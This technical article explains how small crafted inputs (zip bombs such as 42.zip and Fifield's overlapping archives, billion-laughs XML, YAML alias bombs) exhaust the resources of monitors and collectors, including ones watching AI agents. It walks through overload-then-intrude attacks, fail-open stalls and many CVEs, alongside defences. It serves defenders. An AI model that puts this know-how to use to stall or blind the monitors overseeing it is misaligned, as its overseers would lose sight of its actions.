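# Resource-exhaustion inputs that blind a monitoring system

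## How data alone can stall a monitor

A resource-exhaustion input is a piece of data that takes far more time, memory, call stack or disk space to process than expected for its size. Any program that accepts data from outside can receive one. A monitor is a program that reads records of what another system does and raises an alert or blocks an action. While a monitor processes such an input, it examines no other records, but the system it watches (an office network, a web server, an AI agent) may well keep running. This period is called a stall. It becomes unobserved time if the monitor examines the events from that period too late to act on them, or never examines them.

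The records a monitor reads, such as log lines, messages, files and copies of network packets, are collectively called telemetry. Some of their content nearly always comes from the party being monitored. A web server's log contains the exact addresses that visitors requested, and a copied packet contains whatever its sender put in it. A monitor can't do its job if it refuses all such data, so the important question is how much work a sender can impose through data alone.

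### The path of one record

Suppose a file server reports to a monitor each time somebody opens a file. The server sends the report over the network, probably in a compressed batch with several hundred others. The monitor first copies the batch into a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory that holds data until it can be processed. Once the buffer is full, new batches must wait or are lost.

Next the monitor decompresses the batch. This takes processor time, plus memory or disk space for the result. The amount depends on the size of the decompressed data, which can't be determined from the size of the compressed batch. The monitor then parses the text, splitting it into fields such as a time, a user name and a file name. Parsing uses processor time and sometimes a scarcer resource, the call stack, which is the region of memory where a program keeps track of calls that have not yet returned.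 Common text formats such as JSON and XML allow values inside other values, and many parsers handle this by calling themselves once for each level of nesting. Each unfinished call takes up part of the stack. The stack is often only a few megabytes, and a program that overruns it usually crashes.

The monitor then stores information in tables, such as which connections are open and how often each user has failed to log in. Every new entry takes memory, and every lookup takes processor time. Matching the record against the monitor's rules, many of which are text patterns, takes more processor time. If a rule applies, the monitor writes an alert to disk and notifies somebody.

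Real monitors follow this outline with variations. *Bro* describes a network monitor that Paxson built at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A filter picks out the packets of interest, an "event engine" reduces them to higher-level events, and an interpreter runs the site's own policy scripts on those events. The scripts can update tables, record to disk and send notifications in real time. Experimenters later made Bro fall behind in its table operations, and Snort, another network monitor, in its pattern matching. In a simple design, a record that is slow to process at even one stage delays everything behind it.

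The usual measure of such an input is its amplification, the ratio of the work or output it causes to its own size. A one-kilobyte record that expands to one megabyte has an amplification of about 1,000.

### Typical cost and worst cost

Programmers tend to choose methods that are fast on typical input (the average case), but these methods can be far slower on the least favourable input of the same size (the worst case). *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, a section of an online guide to secure programming, gives the example of quicksort, a common sorting method. To sort *n* items, quicksort normally needs a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, but in the worst case the number is proportional to *n*². For 100,000 items, that is roughly 1.7 million steps in the average case and 10 billion in the worst case, about 6,000 times as many.

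The bad case almost never occurs in randomly ordered data, so a team that tests its monitor on last month's logs will probably miss it. A sender can still cause it by choosing the data deliberately.

How quickly the worst case becomes unmanageable depends on how the work grows with the size of the input. Doubling the input doubles the work if growth is linear and quadruples it if growth is quadratic. If growth is exponential, each added element doubles the work.

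| Elements in the input (*n*) | Linear (*n* steps) | Quadratic (*n*² steps) | Exponential (2ⁿ steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion | a number with 30,103 digits |

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the exponential method needs about 18 minutes for 40 elements, and at 100 elements no faster machine would make it practical. The quadratic method is harmless at 40 elements, but at 100,000, which could be the characters of a single 100-kilobyte record, it takes ten seconds, while the linear method takes a tenth of a millisecond. If ordinary records arrive at 1,000 a second, another 10,000 arrive before the monitor finishes that one.

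Programmers can also easily write quadratic-time code by accident. For example, a parser might receive a long record in pieces and reread it from the beginning each time another piece arrives. For *k* pieces, it reads 1 + 2 + … + *k* = *k*(*k* + 1)/2 pieces. Nobody notices the six readings that three pieces require, but 1,000 pieces require 500,500.

Faults of this class still turn up in current monitors. In January 2026, OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, published *CVE-2026-22263* (2026), an entry on Suricata, a network monitor that can run as either a detector or a blocker. From version 8.0.0 until the fix in 8.0.3, Suricata took quadratic time to parse web request headers that stretched over several packets, and OSV lists no workaround other than updating. Red Hat's entry, also titled *CVE-2026-22263*, says specially crafted headers can cause a significant slowdown and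 rates the fault as moderate. The OSV entry gives a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, based on a low loss of availability and no loss of confidentiality or integrity. That score seems fair for a web server that becomes sluggish but less obviously fair for a monitor, because it leaves out whatever passes unexamined while the monitor is slow.

### Neither a break-in nor a flood

A resource-exhaustion input gives a monitor far too much work to do, though the monitor runs only its own code and may run it exactly as its programmers wrote it. Security teams are much more familiar with another kind of parser failure, in which a malformed record causes a badly written parser to write outside its own memory. A skilled attacker can exploit that failure to run his own instructions on the monitor's machine.

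Protection against memory corruption therefore does little against inputs that make code run too long. Java checks every memory access, which rules out the ordinary forms of memory corruption. *HotFuzz* (Blair, Mambretti and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that evolves inputs to Java code, keeping those that make the code run longest. The team nonetheless reported 26 previously unknown faults of this kind in Java's standard library and 132 more across 47 popular add-on libraries, and both IBM and Oracle confirmed findings. These totals are approximate, because the team counted a piece of code as faulty if some input pushed its running time past a threshold they had chosen, and they expected some false positives.

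Writing outside its own memory is an error in any program, but slowness is an error only relative to how fast the program is expected to run. Blair and colleagues point out that a delay of several milliseconds may be serious for a financial trading program but not matter for a web service that handles requests in the background. They also note that an attack doesn't need to trigger the worst case, only a case that is bad enough. A monitor is expected to keep up with the rate at which records arrive. If 1,000 records arrive each second and one process handles them all, it has an average of one millisecond for each. Any input that keeps the average above that makes the process fall behind, regardless of how processing time grows with input size.

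A flood, by contrast, consists of many records that each take little work to process, and the sender uses bandwidth for every unit of work the monitor does. An operator can detect a flood by counting records or bytes per second and can limit it at the same point. Those counts barely change when one small record takes ten seconds to process. In practice the two methods overlap, because a sender can combine them by sending a moderate number of records that each take a moderate amount of work.

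### When the monitor fails, what happens to the activity?

The damage from a stall depends largely on where the monitor sits. A passive monitor reads a copy of the activity, such as traffic duplicated by a network switch, so the activity continues whether or not the monitor keeps up. An inline monitor sits in the path of the activity, and each action must pass through it before taking effect. A monitor fails open if activity continues unexamined after the failure, and fails closed if activity stops.

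In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) applied the terms "fail-open" and "fail-closed", used most often for firewalls, to network monitors. A good firewall fails closed, meaning that it blocks all access to the network when it crashes, which is inconvenient but safe. A passive monitor does not control the network, so traffic continues when it fails, and Ptacek and Newsham concluded that it is "inherently fail-open". An attacker who crashes the monitor or exhausts its resources can proceed as if it were not there. They considered resource exhaustion the harder problem because a monitor can run out of resources at many different points, while programmers can easily fix a crash bug once somebody has found it, although finding every such bug is harder.

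Ptacek and Newsham also tried their attacks, including denial of service, on four of the most popular commercial monitors of the day, and reported that all four were vulnerable to every class of attack. Those tests date from 1998 and are weak evidence about present products. But the argument about passive monitors depends on the monitor's position, not on these tests, and would apply even to a flawless product if it can run out of some resource. An operator can add a separate mechanism that halts the watched system when the monitor stops reporting, which needs a reliable way to tell a stalled monitor from an idle one.

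An inline monitor can fail closed, but it does not do so automatically. When it stalls, traffic piles up in front of it and legitimate users suffer, so some inline products deliberately fail open under heavy load, letting part of the traffic through with little or no analysis. However, an official requirement for these products, reproduced by ATO Pathways in *SRG-NET-000235*, requires the monitor to fail to a secure state, with access controls still in force, when its hardware, software or firmware fails at start-up or shutdown or aborts suddenly during operation. This wording fits a crash well but a stall badly, because a monitor that is still running, only forty seconds behind, has not aborted. Failing closed also lets the sender stop everybody's work by stalling the monitor.

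### Paxson on attacking the monitor

A month earlier, Paxson (1997) had treated the monitor as a target in *Attacks on the monitor*. He wrote that he knew of no published discussion of attacks meant to subvert a network intrusion detector, apart from one treatment of monitors that fail to keep up under high load. He assumed that the attacker knows the monitor's algorithms and source code but controls only one end of the connection and has not seen the site's policy script. He sorted the attacks into overload, crash and subterfuge. Subterfuge misleads a monitor that is working normally, without exhausting its resources.

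Paxson's *Overload attacks* (1997) describes an overload attack in two phases. The attacker first loads the monitor until it cannot keep up, then attempts the intrusion that the monitor would otherwise have detected. Load can build up at the packet filter, in the event engine, or in logging to disk. Paxson thought the filter was the easiest to overload because Bro's filter was fixed and public. He thought events were harder to exploit because he had designed them to require little processing, so only events for which the policy script does a lot of work would give an attacker much leverage. This point already includes the idea of amplification, though most of the discussion concerns volume alone.

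Paxson's defences against overload rely heavily on the attacker's ignorance. One is to keep the monitor's exact power and typical load uncertain, so the attacker cannot be sure the first phase has worked. Another is to shed load under stress, for example by no longer capturing web traffic, though Paxson notes that an attacker who knows what the monitor drops will hide the intrusion in that traffic. Secrecy helps even less against an input designed to take excessive resources to decompress or parse, because the code for those stages is the same at every site and, by Paxson's own assumption, the attacker has read it.

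In *Crash attacks* (1997), Paxson distinguished crashes caused by coding errors, which careful programming and testing might prevent, from crashes caused by exhausted memory or disk, which he considered harder to defend against. Even a monitor without memory leaks has to store something about each active connection, and an attacker can send traffic that makes it store a lot. Exhausting the disk may do less damage, since a monitor with no disk space might lose its archive but still send alerts.

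Bro had two provisions for this case. The first was a watchdog timer that went off every *T* seconds and checked whether the event engine was still processing the same packet as at the previous check. If so, the watchdog logged this and killed the monitor. The second was in the script that had started Bro, which detected the exit and started a simple program to record the same traffic for later study. Paxson acknowledged that the intrusion is then recorded but not detected in real time, and that there is a short gap before the recorder starts.

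The watchdog sensibly used an operating system alarm rather than one of Bro's own timers, since a jammed engine can't be relied on to time itself. The same concern applies to another of Bro's safeguards, a regular count of received and dropped packets, because the event engine produces that count. A watchdog of this type is designed to catch a single packet that takes far too long to process, so it would probably miss a slowdown made up of small delays across many packets, as in the Suricata fault of 2026.

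### One-way links

Some operators put the monitor behind a one-way link, which carries data to the monitor and nothing back to the sender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a device that does this a data diode (*Data Diode*). The strongest versions enforce the direction in hardware that is "physically unable to send any information at all back to the source network" (NIST, *unidirectional gateway*). These devices belong to a wider family called cross domain solutions. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2021) lists among that family's uses a central audit or monitoring system fed from several networks with different secrecy levels.

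The arrangement prevents anyone on the watched side from opening an interactive session with the monitor, such as a login. If the operator allows only telemetry into the link, it blocks commands as well. The sender also gets no reply through the link that could show whether the monitor is overloaded.

Data that takes a lot of computation to process can stall a monitor without any command or reply. It crosses the one-way link in the permitted direction as telemetry, which the link exists to deliver, and the monitor then decompresses and parses it like any other record. The link makes the overload worse because it has no path for backpressure, the signal an overloaded receiver uses on an ordinary connection to tell the sender to slow down. The sender keeps sending, and the receiving side loses whatever it cannot hold.

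Official guidance treats controlling the direction of data flow and checking its content as separate problems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists data diodes and content filters as different components, and *Content Filtering* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, covers filters in both one-way and two-way gateways. But a content filter has to open and parse data to inspect it, so, like the monitor, it needs protection from input that takes excessive resources to process.

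## Decompression bombs

A decompression bomb is a small piece of compressed data that expands to far more than the recipient can process or store. People usually call it a zip bomb when it is a zip archive. According to PortSwigger's *Decompression could give modern web apps a touch of the bends*, attackers historically used zip bombs to tie up antivirus software while they smuggled malware past it.

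### Why repetitive data shrinks so far

Most zip archives use a compression method called DEFLATE, which works by removing repetition. *Compression algorithm (deflate)*, Bazel's copy of the documentation, describes how the compressor looks for strings of bytes that have already occurred within the previous 32 kilobytes. It replaces each repeat with two numbers, the distance back to the earlier copy and the number of bytes to copy, which can't exceed 258. It then gives the most common values the shortest codes.

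Logs compress well under this scheme because consecutive lines often differ only in a timestamp or user name. The extreme case is a file of one character repeated millions of times. After the first byte, nearly every instruction in the compressed version is to go back one byte and copy 258 bytes.

Each code in DEFLATE takes at least one bit, so a distance and a length together take at least two. Two bits of input can therefore produce at most 258 bytes of output, and one byte can produce at most 4 × 258 = 1,032. Mark Adler, who co-wrote the standard DEFLATE library zlib, calculated this limit. It appears in zlib's *Technical Details* alongside a test that came close to it, in which a 50 MB file of zeros shrank to about 49 KB. Typical data shrinks by a factor of two to five.

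The limit of 1,032 to 1 comes from DEFLATE's codes. A method designed for long runs could store the same 50 MB of zeros in five bytes, a ratio of 10 million to 1. A receiver that accepts several compression methods therefore can't rely on DEFLATE's limit.

Decompression needs little memory. zlib typically uses no more than 40 KB, mainly to store the most recent 32 KB of output so that it can copy from it. Memory runs out when the calling program keeps the whole output, for example to parse it as a single document. A program that examines and discards each piece of output takes longer to finish but doesn't run out of memory.

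### Archives inside archives

Compressed zeros are repetitive, so compressing them again shrinks them further. The best-known zip bomb, 42.zip, whose author is unknown, uses this effect. It is 42,374 bytes long and contains sixteen archives, each of which contains sixteen more, and so on through five levels. Each of the 16⁵ = 1,048,576 archives at the bottom contains one file of about 4.3 GB, for a total of 4.5 petabytes (4.5 million GB).

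A program has to unpack every layer to produce that output. The first round yields only 558,432 bytes, about thirteen times the size of the archive, and most zip programs stop there. An antivirus scanner has a reason to continue, because malware may be in an inner archive. Russ Cox made a 440-byte archive that contains a copy of itself, so a program that keeps unpacking it never finishes. Scanner developers responded by limiting their products to unpacking only a few layers, which PortSwigger describes as standard in modern products.

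### Overlapping files

*A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) describes an archive that gets around that defence by expanding fully in a single round. A zip archive ends with an index that lists each file and where its data begins. A typical unpacking program decompresses whatever each entry points to, without checking whether another entry has already used the same bytes. In Fifield's design the files overlap, so a single block of highly compressed data forms part of every file. Each additional file adds only a few dozen bytes to the archive but another full copy of the block's decompressed data to the output.

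The output grows with the square of the archive's size. Suppose an archive of *X* bytes lists *N* files, and each file costs *h* bytes for its entries. The shared block gets the remaining *X* − *hN* bytes and expands by a factor *C* of about 1,032. The total output is then

*S* = *C* × *N* × (*X* − *hN*).

An archive with few files expands to few copies of the block, but with too many files, the entries leave no room for the block. The output is greatest when the entries and the block each take half the space, at *N* = *X*/(2*h*), which gives *S* = *CX*²/(4*h*). Doubling the archive's size quadruples the output, because the archive then has room for twice as many files, each expanding to twice the size.

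Fifield derives this result from a simplified model in which *h* is 81 bytes. For an archive of 42,374 bytes, made the same size as 42.zip, the formula gives about 5.7 GB. The real archive produces 5.46 GB, which is less because the model ignores file names. His second example is 233 times as large and produces about 51,500 times as much output. Quadratic growth would give about 54,500 times as much, but this archive reaches the zip format's limits of roughly 4.3 GB per file and 65,535 files. A 64-bit extension to the format removes those limits for programs that support it.

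The times below assume that a program produces 200 MB of output a second.

| Archive | Compressed size | Output | Time at 200 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DEFLATE stream at the 1,032 limit | 42 kB | 44 MB | 0.2 seconds |
| 42.zip, first layer only | 42 kB | 0.56 MB | 0.003 seconds |
| 42.zip, all six layers | 42 kB | 4.5 PB | 261 days |
| Fifield, small | 42 kB | 5.5 GB | 27 seconds |
| Fifield, medium | 9.9 MB | 281 TB | 16 days |
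| Fifield, large (64-bit extension) | 46 MB | 4.5 PB | 261 days |

No monitor would work on one archive for 16 days, because the disk would fill up or an operator would step in long before then. The smallest archive may cause more trouble in practice. It would pass almost any size limit on e-mail attachments, and if ordinary records arrive at 1,000 a second, 27,000 arrive while the monitor unpacks it.

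### The ClamAV scanner in 2019

Mail servers often use ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, to scan incoming messages. Böck (2019), in *clamav*, reported that Fifield's sample files caused extreme spikes in processor use and very long scans. The effect was worst where ClamAV ran as a daemon, a background process that scans files for other programs. The daemon kept the processor busy even after a scan was interrupted, and an administrator could not shut it down gracefully. Böck warned that such a file could make a mail server unusable.

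The daemon's behaviour matters for any monitor that divides its work between processes, because a time limit has to apply in the process that does the work. If the process that requests a scan stops waiting after ten seconds, this saves no resources unless the scanning process is notified and can stop.

The first fix, in version 0.101.3, which ClamAV (2019) announced on 5 August, checked archives for the overlaps characteristic of Fifield's design. The check compared only adjacent pairs of files, so Fifield soon got past it by slightly varying his archives. Until a better fix arrived, administrators could turn off archive scanning, but as Böck pointed out, this left compressed files unscanned.

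The second repair, released later that month in ClamAV's *0.101.4* (2019), limited scanning time to two minutes by default, so the defence no longer depended on recognising the attack. This ended the open-ended scans, but a 42 kB file could still occupy the scanner for two minutes. Lefeuvre (2019), in *Bug#941850*, tried the small archive on the repaired version, and the first scan took 120.8 seconds and ended with the verdict "OK". That is more than four times the 27 seconds in the table, probably because a scanner also has to search the decompressed output.

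Products other than ClamAV also had trouble. VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file through dozens of antivirus engines, recorded time-outs for 15 engines on the 10 MB archive and 13 on the 42 kB one, according to lists that Fifield reproduced. A time-out on VirusTotal doesn't prove that the same product would stall on a customer's machine, where its settings may differ. No engine timed out on the largest archive. Fifield suggested this might be because some of them did not support the 64-bit extension, which would mean that they avoided the stall only because they could not read the file.

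### Compressed telemetry

A monitor can be exposed to decompression bombs even if it never scans archives, because many systems send their telemetry as web requests with compressed bodies. These requests often go to a collector, a program that gathers records from many machines and forwards them for storage or analysis. If a collector crashes, the monitor behind it receives nothing, which can be mistaken for a period without incidents.

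The OpenTelemetry Collector, a widely used open-source example, had this weakness until June 2024. OpenTelemetry's *Security vulnerability in OTel Collector confighttp and configgrpc (CVE-2024-36129)* (2024) describes the flaw, which Miroslav Stampar of the security firm 7ASecurity found. When a compressed request arrived over HTTP, the collector checked only its compressed size against the limit. It then decompressed the body without any limit and could crash. At DEFLATE's compression ratio, a 20 MiB limit on compressed size would still admit a body that expands to about 20 GiB.

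The collector also accepted requests over gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs, but its decompressor for the zstd compression format ignored gRPC's size limits. If the operator required authentication, an attacker needed valid credentials to exploit the HTTP fault but not the gRPC fault, because the collector decompressed gRPC requests before checking who had sent them. Requiring credentials would also be little protection against a compromised machine that already has permission to send its logs.

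The developers released fixes within a few working days. The HTTP limit now also applies to the decompressed size, with a default of 20 MiB, while gRPC messages have a limit of 4 MiB. Clients that legitimately send larger requests get an error. OpenTelemetry expected this to affect few clients, but acknowledged that the collector had no good way of showing operators how large their requests were, so operators could not easily check in advance which clients the new limit would cut off.

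Similar faults have kept appearing in monitoring software, several of them involving Snappy, a compression method built for speed. A block of Snappy data begins with its declared uncompressed size. A program that reserves that much memory without checking the size can run out before it has decompressed anything. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26931* (2026) describes insufficient checking of this size in Metricbeat, Elastic's program for gathering measurements from servers. VictoriaMetrics, a database for such measurements, had request size limits, but according to Exploit Intel its Snappy decoder did not apply them.

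In May 2026 the same kind of fault was disclosed in Prometheus, itself a monitoring system. Anyone who could reach one of its web addresses could make it run out of memory by sending a small Snappy-compressed request, without logging in. The operating system would then end the process, leaving the monitoring "completely unavailable" (*CVE-2026-42154*, 2026). Kibana, a program for searching and displaying logs, had a milder fault that month. An attacker had to log in first, but Kibana processed the compressed request before checking what that user was allowed to do (GCVE, *CWE-400*).

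Disk space can run out in the same way. An entry at cve.yack.one concerns a network analysis platform that lets users upload compressed traffic recordings or log files. A small upload could fill the disk that the platform's components share. One of these components is Zeek, formerly Paxson's Bro. Paxson thought a monitor with a full disk might lose only its archive, but this platform's search engine and log processor use the same disk, so filling it puts them at risk too.

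Some monitors fetch records from the watched machines instead of waiting to receive them, so a decompression bomb can arrive in the reply. Python programs commonly use the urllib3 library to make web requests. HTTP allows a server to compress a reply several times, and urllib3 accepted any number of these compression steps, according to *CVE-2025-66418 & CVE-2025-66471 fixed in urllib3 2.6.0*, a notice Coopersmith (2025) relayed to a security mailing list. Version 2.6.0, released in December 2025, limits them to five, according to OSV (2026).

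That release also fixed a fault in the feature that lets a program read a large reply in small portions. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66471* (2025), earlier versions kept excess output in an internal buffer, so a program could ask for a small portion and still end up holding a lot of decompressed data.

urllib3's safeguard still had two gaps. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21441* (2026), published in January, reported that when a server redirected the program to another address, urllib3 read and decompressed the whole body of the redirect message. Vulners' *CVE-2026-44432 urllib3* later recorded that versions from 2.6.0 up to 2.7.0 could decompress an entire Brotli-compressed reply when the program asked for its second portion. The developers had understood the problem since at least December 2025 but still had to find each code path that lacked the safeguard.

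### Comparing the defences

The most direct defence is to count the bytes the decompressor outputs and stop at a fixed total. If it outputs 200 MB a second, a limit of 20 MiB stops the work after about a tenth of a second, however the sender achieved the expansion. The count has to cover the whole archive or request, including any inner layers. A limit of 100 MB per file would let through every file in Fifield's 42 kB archive, which contains 250 files of about 22 MB each.

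The receiver also has to count the actual decompressed output rather than add up the sizes listed in the archive's index, because, as Fifield notes, those sizes may not match the files' contents. A declared size is useful only when it exceeds the limit, because the receiver can then refuse the data without decompressing it.

A ratio cap stops decompression when the output becomes too large relative to the input. With a cap of 100, a 42 kB archive could produce no more than 4.2 MB. But a ratio cap doesn't limit total output size, since a 1 GB upload could still expand to 100 GB. It also rejects harmless data that is very repetitive, such as zlib's test file of zeros.

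The receiver must check the decompression ratio often enough while decompressing. Envoy, a program that relays traffic between cloud services, capped this ratio for zstd, but its developers had put the check at the wrong depth in a nested loop, so memory use could still grow enormously. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the fault as published in June 2026.

Nesting caps work against 42.zip and archives that contain themselves, but not against Fifield's files, which have only one layer. They also limit output only loosely. Five successive DEFLATE steps could in theory expand data by a factor of 1,032⁵, or about 10¹⁵. Real data would fall well short of that, but even two steps allow expansion of up to about a million to 1. With a lower cap, a scanner leaves more nested content unread, because it stops at the last permitted layer.

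| Defence | 42.zip, if the receiver unpacks inner layers | Fifield's archives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count total output | Stops it | Stops them | Rejects large legitimate data |
| Cap the ratio | Stops it if the cap covers all layers | Stops them | No fixed total; rejects very repetitive data |
| Cap nesting | Stops it | No effect | Leaves deeper layers unread |
| Reject overlapping files | No effect | Stops them | Rejects some legitimate archives |

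The last defence in the table checks for overlapping files, the defining feature of Fifield's design. Adler wrote such a check for unzip, the standard unpacking program on Unix systems. It records which parts of the archive it has already covered and rejects the archive as invalid if a new file begins inside one of them. Durbin (2024), in *[CVE-2024-0450] Quoted zip-bomb protection for zipfile*, announced a fix in March 2024 that makes Python's zip library reject overlapping files too.

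Such a check has to be part of the program that unpacks the archive. The zip format does not define a single way to find the index of files, so a separate filter and the unpacking program may find different indexes in the same archive. A filter placed in front of a monitor could therefore approve one set of files while the monitor unpacks another.

Structural checks also reject legitimate archives. Adler's check stopped developers from building the Firefox browser on Debian, a version of Linux, because one of Firefox's files places its index at the start instead of the end. The file contained no overlaps, and Debian's *[SECURITY] [DLA 1846-2] unzip regression update* made an exception for it. A contributor to Mageia, another version of Linux, complained in *unzip new security issue CVE-2019-13232* (2019) that the check had broken the build of the LibreOffice office suite by rejecting a source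 archive in use for nearly a decade.

False alarms of this kind lasted for years. Verver (2025), in *Large ZIP files trigger spurious possible zip bomb errors*, found that unzip on Fedora Linux rejected many ordinary archives larger than 4 GB. When he tested an archive of fifty 100 MB files, unzip got as far as the forty-second, then stopped with a warning about a possible zip bomb. The zip specification is unclear about the size of a small record that may follow each file, and unzip had assumed the wrong size. Adler had corrected this in 2022, but Fedora had not applied the correction, which conflicted with a switch Fedora had added to turn the detection off.

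Fifield disputes that unpacking overlapping files is necessarily a fault in unzip, since he can find no rule of the format that it breaks. He accepts structural checks as a first pass, but argues that defenders should limit the time, memory and disk space that the unpacking program can use, because trying to list and block every known kind of bomb will miss the next one. The server software behind Mozilla's site for browser add-ons already did this when he tried his files on a local copy. The archive expanded as fast as the disk allowed until a time limit expired, then the system killed the process and eventually deleted the output.

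## Documents that expand or nest without limit

Once a monitor has decompressed a record, it has to parse the text inside, which is often in a format such as XML, JSON or YAML. Two features of these formats can make a small document take a lot of time or memory to parse. XML and YAML let a document refer to something it has already defined, so a short reference can stand for much longer text. All three formats also let values contain other values, to any depth.

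### The billion laughs

An XML entity is a name that stands for a piece of text. Someone writing a manual might define an entity called `product` once, then write `&product;` wherever the product's name belongs. The parser replaces each reference with the text. The definitions go at the top of the document, in the document type definition (DTD).

An entity's text may contain references to other entities, so the text can multiply. Suppose one entity stands for a short word, a second for two copies of the first, and a third for two copies of the second. A reference to the third then produces four copies of the word. If there are *k* levels of entities above the word, and each entity refers *b* times to the one below it, a single reference to the top entity produces *bᵏ* copies.

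The billion laughs attack, known since at least 2002, uses nine levels of references, with ten references at each level to the one below. It expands to a billion copies of the three-byte word "lol", which gives the attack its name.

| Levels above the word | Copies of the word | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 bytes |
| 1 | 10 | 30 bytes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 kB |
| 6 | 1 million | 3 MB |
| 9 | 1 billion | 3 GB |

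The document is smaller than one kilobyte, so it expands by a factor of about three million. Entity expansion has no fixed limit, unlike DEFLATE, which can't expand data by more than 1,032 to 1 in one step. Each additional level of entities adds fewer than 100 bytes to the document and multiplies the output by ten.

A parser that builds the expanded document in memory needs at least 3 GB. One that passes text on in small pieces needs far less memory but still has to produce a billion copies, which takes 15 seconds at 200 MB a second.

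A simple countermeasure is to reject documents whose entities are heavily nested. A variant called quadratic blowup gets around it with a single long entity and many references to it. Suppose a document of *X* bytes contains an entity of *m* bytes, and each reference takes *r* bytes. There is room for (*X* − *m*)/*r* references, so the output is

*S* = *m* × (*X* − *m*)/*r*.

The output is greatest when the entity takes up half the document, which gives *S* = *X*²/(4*r*), where *S* is the output size, *X* is the document size and *r* is the length of a reference. The shortest reference is three bytes, so a 100 kB document can hold a 50 kB entity and about 16,700 references to it, and expands to about 830 MB. Doubling the document's size quadruples the output, as with Fifield's overlapping archives. The amplification is about 8,300, far below that of the billion laughs, but a 100 kB document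 is not unusual.

### YAML aliases and Kubernetes

YAML, a format used mostly for configuration files, has a similar feature. An author can label a value and later repeat it with an alias, a short reference to the label. A list of aliases can also be labeled, so the number of copies multiplies at each level, as it does with entities.

A parser can keep the parsed document small by storing each alias as a pointer to the existing copy of the data. The document still expands if a later step writes it out in full, for example to convert it to JSON, which has no aliases. A monitor that converts all its records to one format therefore needs a limit on the conversion too.

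The best-known case of this fault occurred in Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines. *From stackoverflow to CVE* (raesene, 2019) traces its discovery to a user of the question site Stack Overflow, who submitted a lightly modified version of a published YAML example to a cluster and saw very high processor and memory use. OSV's *GHSA-74fp-r6jw-h4mp* (2023) reproduces a file with nine references at each of nine levels, which expands to 9⁹, or about 387 million, copies of a three-letter word.

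A sender could overload the Kubernetes API server, the program that receives instructions for the cluster, by passing it the YAML directly with an ordinary tool for making web requests. In raesene's tests, a relatively small number of requests put the server out of action. The problem had at first seemed to affect only the user's own machine, because kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line program, parses the file there before sending it.

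The same reasoning applies to a monitor that relies on a program on the watched machine to check records before sending them. Whoever controls that machine can skip the check and send records directly.

The attack on Kubernetes normally required an account with permission to create a certain kind of object, but some older configurations accepted YAML from anybody. raesene advised operators to restrict anonymous access, but cautioned that some monitoring tools depend on it. Kubernetes released fixes for versions 1.13 to 1.16, and AttackerKB's *Kubectl/API Server YAML parsing vulnerable to "Billion Laughs" Attack* also lists every version from 1.0 to 1.12 as affected.

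The fault lay in go-yaml, a parsing library that Kubernetes used. Its author quickly fixed the affected version but saw no need for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, because in his view the original code complied with the YAML specification. The Go programming language's security team did not think it was their role to assign one. raesene understood both positions but worried about the result, because many organisations rely on automated scanners that look for CVEs to learn which libraries need updating, and go-yaml had about 36,000 code references on GitHub alone. A team that scanned its monitor this way could have had the faulty library and received no warning.

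### Limits on expansion

The simplest defence for XML is to refuse any document that contains a DTD, since a document without one can't define entities. This blocks no legitimate documents if the senders never use DTDs, which is likely for telemetry. Even some formats that rely on DTDs can be parsed without them. In the BaseX mailing list thread *Protecting against XML vulnerabilities*, one contributor turns off DTD processing for DITA, a format for technical manuals. A DTD can also supply default values for a document's attributes, but he can do without these because he already knows them.

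A receiver that must accept entities can limit how many replacements it makes. In the Progress programming language, the default limit is 50,000 per document (Progress' *ENTITY-EXPANSION-LIMIT attribute*). The billion laughs attack requires more than 1.1 billion replacements, so this limit stops it almost at once. But the 100 kB quadratic document above needs only about 16,700, so it would stay within the limit and still expand to 830 MB.

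Expat, a widely used XML parser, limits output instead. By default, it stops when the output is both larger than 8 MiB and more than 100 times the size of the input, according to Expat's *XML security*. It would therefore stop the quadratic document at about 10 MB and the billion laughs document at about 8 MiB.

This protection took a long time to arrive. In *CVE-2013-0340 "Billion Laughs" fixed in Expat 2.4.0*, Pipping (2021) writes that he became interested in detecting the attack in 2008, eight years before he joined the maintenance of Expat. In a June 2020 e-mail, another developer, Nick Wellnhofer, suggested comparing output with input. Pipping doubted the idea for several days before he was convinced, and version 2.4.0 implemented it the following year.

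The 8 MiB threshold lets small documents use entities heavily for legitimate reasons. Thresholds below 4 MiB are known to break some DITA documents. But a one-kilobyte document can still expand about 8,000-fold before Expat stops. At 200 MB a second, each such document takes about 42 milliseconds, so two dozen a second would keep one parser fully occupied. Expat's ratio cap, like others, also sets no fixed total for large inputs. The receiver therefore also needs to limit the size of incoming documents and control how much time one sender can use.

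A parser also uses memory for things other than its output. Expat 2.7.2 fixed a later fault, CVE-2025-59375, that let a document make the parser allocate a large amount of memory. Expat now has a separate limit on disproportionate memory use, and a change to Python's documentation, archived by The Mail Archive, gives the default threshold as 64 MiB.

Operators also need to know which copy of the parser their monitor uses. *bpo-44394* updated Python's bundled copy of Expat to 2.4.1, which resists the billion laughs and quadratic blowup attacks. The documentation still listed Python's XML modules as vulnerable, because an installation may use the operating system's copy of Expat, which can be older.

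Some operators place a filter in front of the receiver that checks each document's structure. Kong, a gateway for web requests, offers one that limits the depth of XML documents and the size of their parts. It reads documents as a stream, so it can check a very large one without storing it all. However, Kong's *XML Threat Protection* explains that the parser has to finish reading an element's name and all its attributes before the filter can measure them. A hundred attributes of 1 GB each could exhaust the machine's memory before that happens. Kong has another setting, for data the parser has not yet processed, to reduce this risk.

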